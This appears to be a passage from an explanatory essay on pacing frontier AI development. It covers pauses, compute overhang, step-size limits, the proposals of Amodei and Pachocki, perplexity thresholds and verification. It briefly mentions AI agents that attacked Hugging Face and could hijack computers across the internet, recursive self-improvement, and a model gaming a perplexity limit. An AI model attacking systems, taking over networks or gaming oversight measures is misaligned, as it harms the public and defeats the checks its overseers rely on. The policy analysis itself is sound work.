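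A high value of v is also a reason to slow down once powerful systems exist. Altman, who preferred short timelines and a slow takeoff in 2023, moved toward this view after the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers may have to pace AI so that there is enough time for "society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

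### What an extra year would be for

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked for work that would make a later pause possible, not for an immediate slowdown. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories wanted Washington to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

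In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slower pace now (Amodei, 2026). Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't deceive people well or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a gold mine of insight into what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

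According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants the time for better operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and more testing and evaluation. He also wants to give the public time to deliberate. More testing helps with faults that show up in behavior, but interpretability is the better answer to Wentworth because it might reveal faults that don't.

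With a six-week cycle, one extra year allows eight full rounds of correction and two years allow 17. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That would leave time for four to eight rounds.

Anthropic has since taken a small step of this kind by postponing the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Six weeks is one cycle in our example, and the extra staff can't fit a second cycle into that time, but they can do a lot of work in parallel. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI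 improving itself, CEO says* reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so the start of the training run depends on results as well as the date.

### What piles up during a pause

While developers train no new frontier models, they can complete more rounds of alignment work on the ones they have. But unless chip production and research are also restricted, the first training run after the pause can use all the chips and ideas that accumulated during it.

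Suppose that each year the computing power available for a training run grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective computation, the product of the two, then grows twelvefold a year. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in effective computation adds 10 points to a model's capability score, as in the earlier example, and that the pause begins just after a developer has finished a model.

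| Length of pause | Full rounds gained | Growth in effective computation | Step at restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1 | 1.3 times | 1.2 points |
| Six months | 4 | 3.5 times | 5.4 points |
| One year | 8 | 12 times | 10.8 points |
| Two years | 17 | 144 times | 21.6 points |

If tests and fixes stay valid for systems up to 10 points stronger, the first model after a pause of more than about 11 months will be outside that range. Researchers would have had extra rounds of work during the pause, but the jump would make much of that work obsolete. A six-week delay like Anthropic's carries little of this risk.

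The table probably overstates how much would accumulate during a long pause. Researchers can't fully test ideas for large models without training any, and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. On the other hand, AIs that do research can keep running on existing chips and producing ideas throughout the pause.

Under a lasting cap on the size of training runs, developers could still train models, but progress would come only from better algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a twelvefold gain in effective computation would take 2.3 years instead of one, and would come in fairly small steps. But if they improved tenfold a year, a cap would lengthen the time needed for a given gain by only 60 percent. This is a serious limitation at present. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who says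 that gains in computing efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. A cap also lets unused chips pile up, so lifting it all at once could still cause a jump.

After a two-year pause, developers could train four models in succession instead of using all the available effective computation at once. If each model used about 3.5 times the effective computation of the last and was tested for six weeks, the process would take 24 weeks plus the training time, and no step would exceed 5.4 points. A company that fears its competitors will be tempted to skip the first three models, so a plan for a pause also needs rules for the restart.

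A gap can also build up when companies keep new models to themselves. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The developer could still study every small step, while everyone else would see a quiet period and then a jump, with no chance to adapt in between.

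### Limiting the step

A pause alone doesn't limit the size of the next step, but a rule could combine a size limit with a minimum wait. If each new system may exceed the last by at most g points and must come at least T weeks later, capability can't rise faster than g/T points a week. With steps of at most 5 points and at least 12 weeks between them, researchers could finish two six-week rounds on each system, and their tests would still be roughly valid for the next one.

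In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) prefers limits of this kind to stopping. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His five principles for legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to Global News.

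If every improvement had to come from the newest model, a 14-day wait before each generation would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 60- to 90-day wait would allow four to six. If each generation were 25 percent more capable than the last, capability could grow up to 330-fold in a year with the 14-day wait and at most about fourfold with the longer waits. In practice, people and older models keep working during the wait, so it slows progress less than in this example. And a single generation could still make a big leap.

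The wait also gives developers time to notice failures. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so a 14-day wait would be long enough. Anthropic took at least 85 days to discover the breach of April 2026, so a 90-day wait would barely be long enough.

To limit the size of steps, developers need a measure that is comparable across companies. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A log-perplexity of 0.76 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among e^0.76, or about 2.1, equally likely tokens. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that nobody crosses until people reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such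 as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. The length of a pause would then depend on when the safety work is done.

OpenAI's history shows that a small drop in perplexity may not mean a small gain in ability. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, OpenAI's systems began answering long-standing questions in mathematics one after another. Nobody had known in advance that this would happen at that level. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The drop from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

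Comparisons between companies are also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 words equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 1,040. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities per token are 0.80 and 0.65, and the second appears to have crossed Pachocki's next threshold. Developers could avoid this problem by measuring per word or per character.

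Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text worse and so seem further from the limit than it is. A perplexity limit also misses progress made after the main training run, for instance through reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think a temporary limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing, and would include it in a broader set of rules.

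Any such rule also needs someone to check it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares Amodei's speed limit with the arms treaties of the Cold War. Satellites could count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the companies have so far given them less access than that, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators would need training measurements to tell a small step from a large one, and these are among the companies' most closely guarded secrets. OpenAI published its perplexity figures even though, as Pachocki acknowledges, they show competitors more clearly where the company stands.
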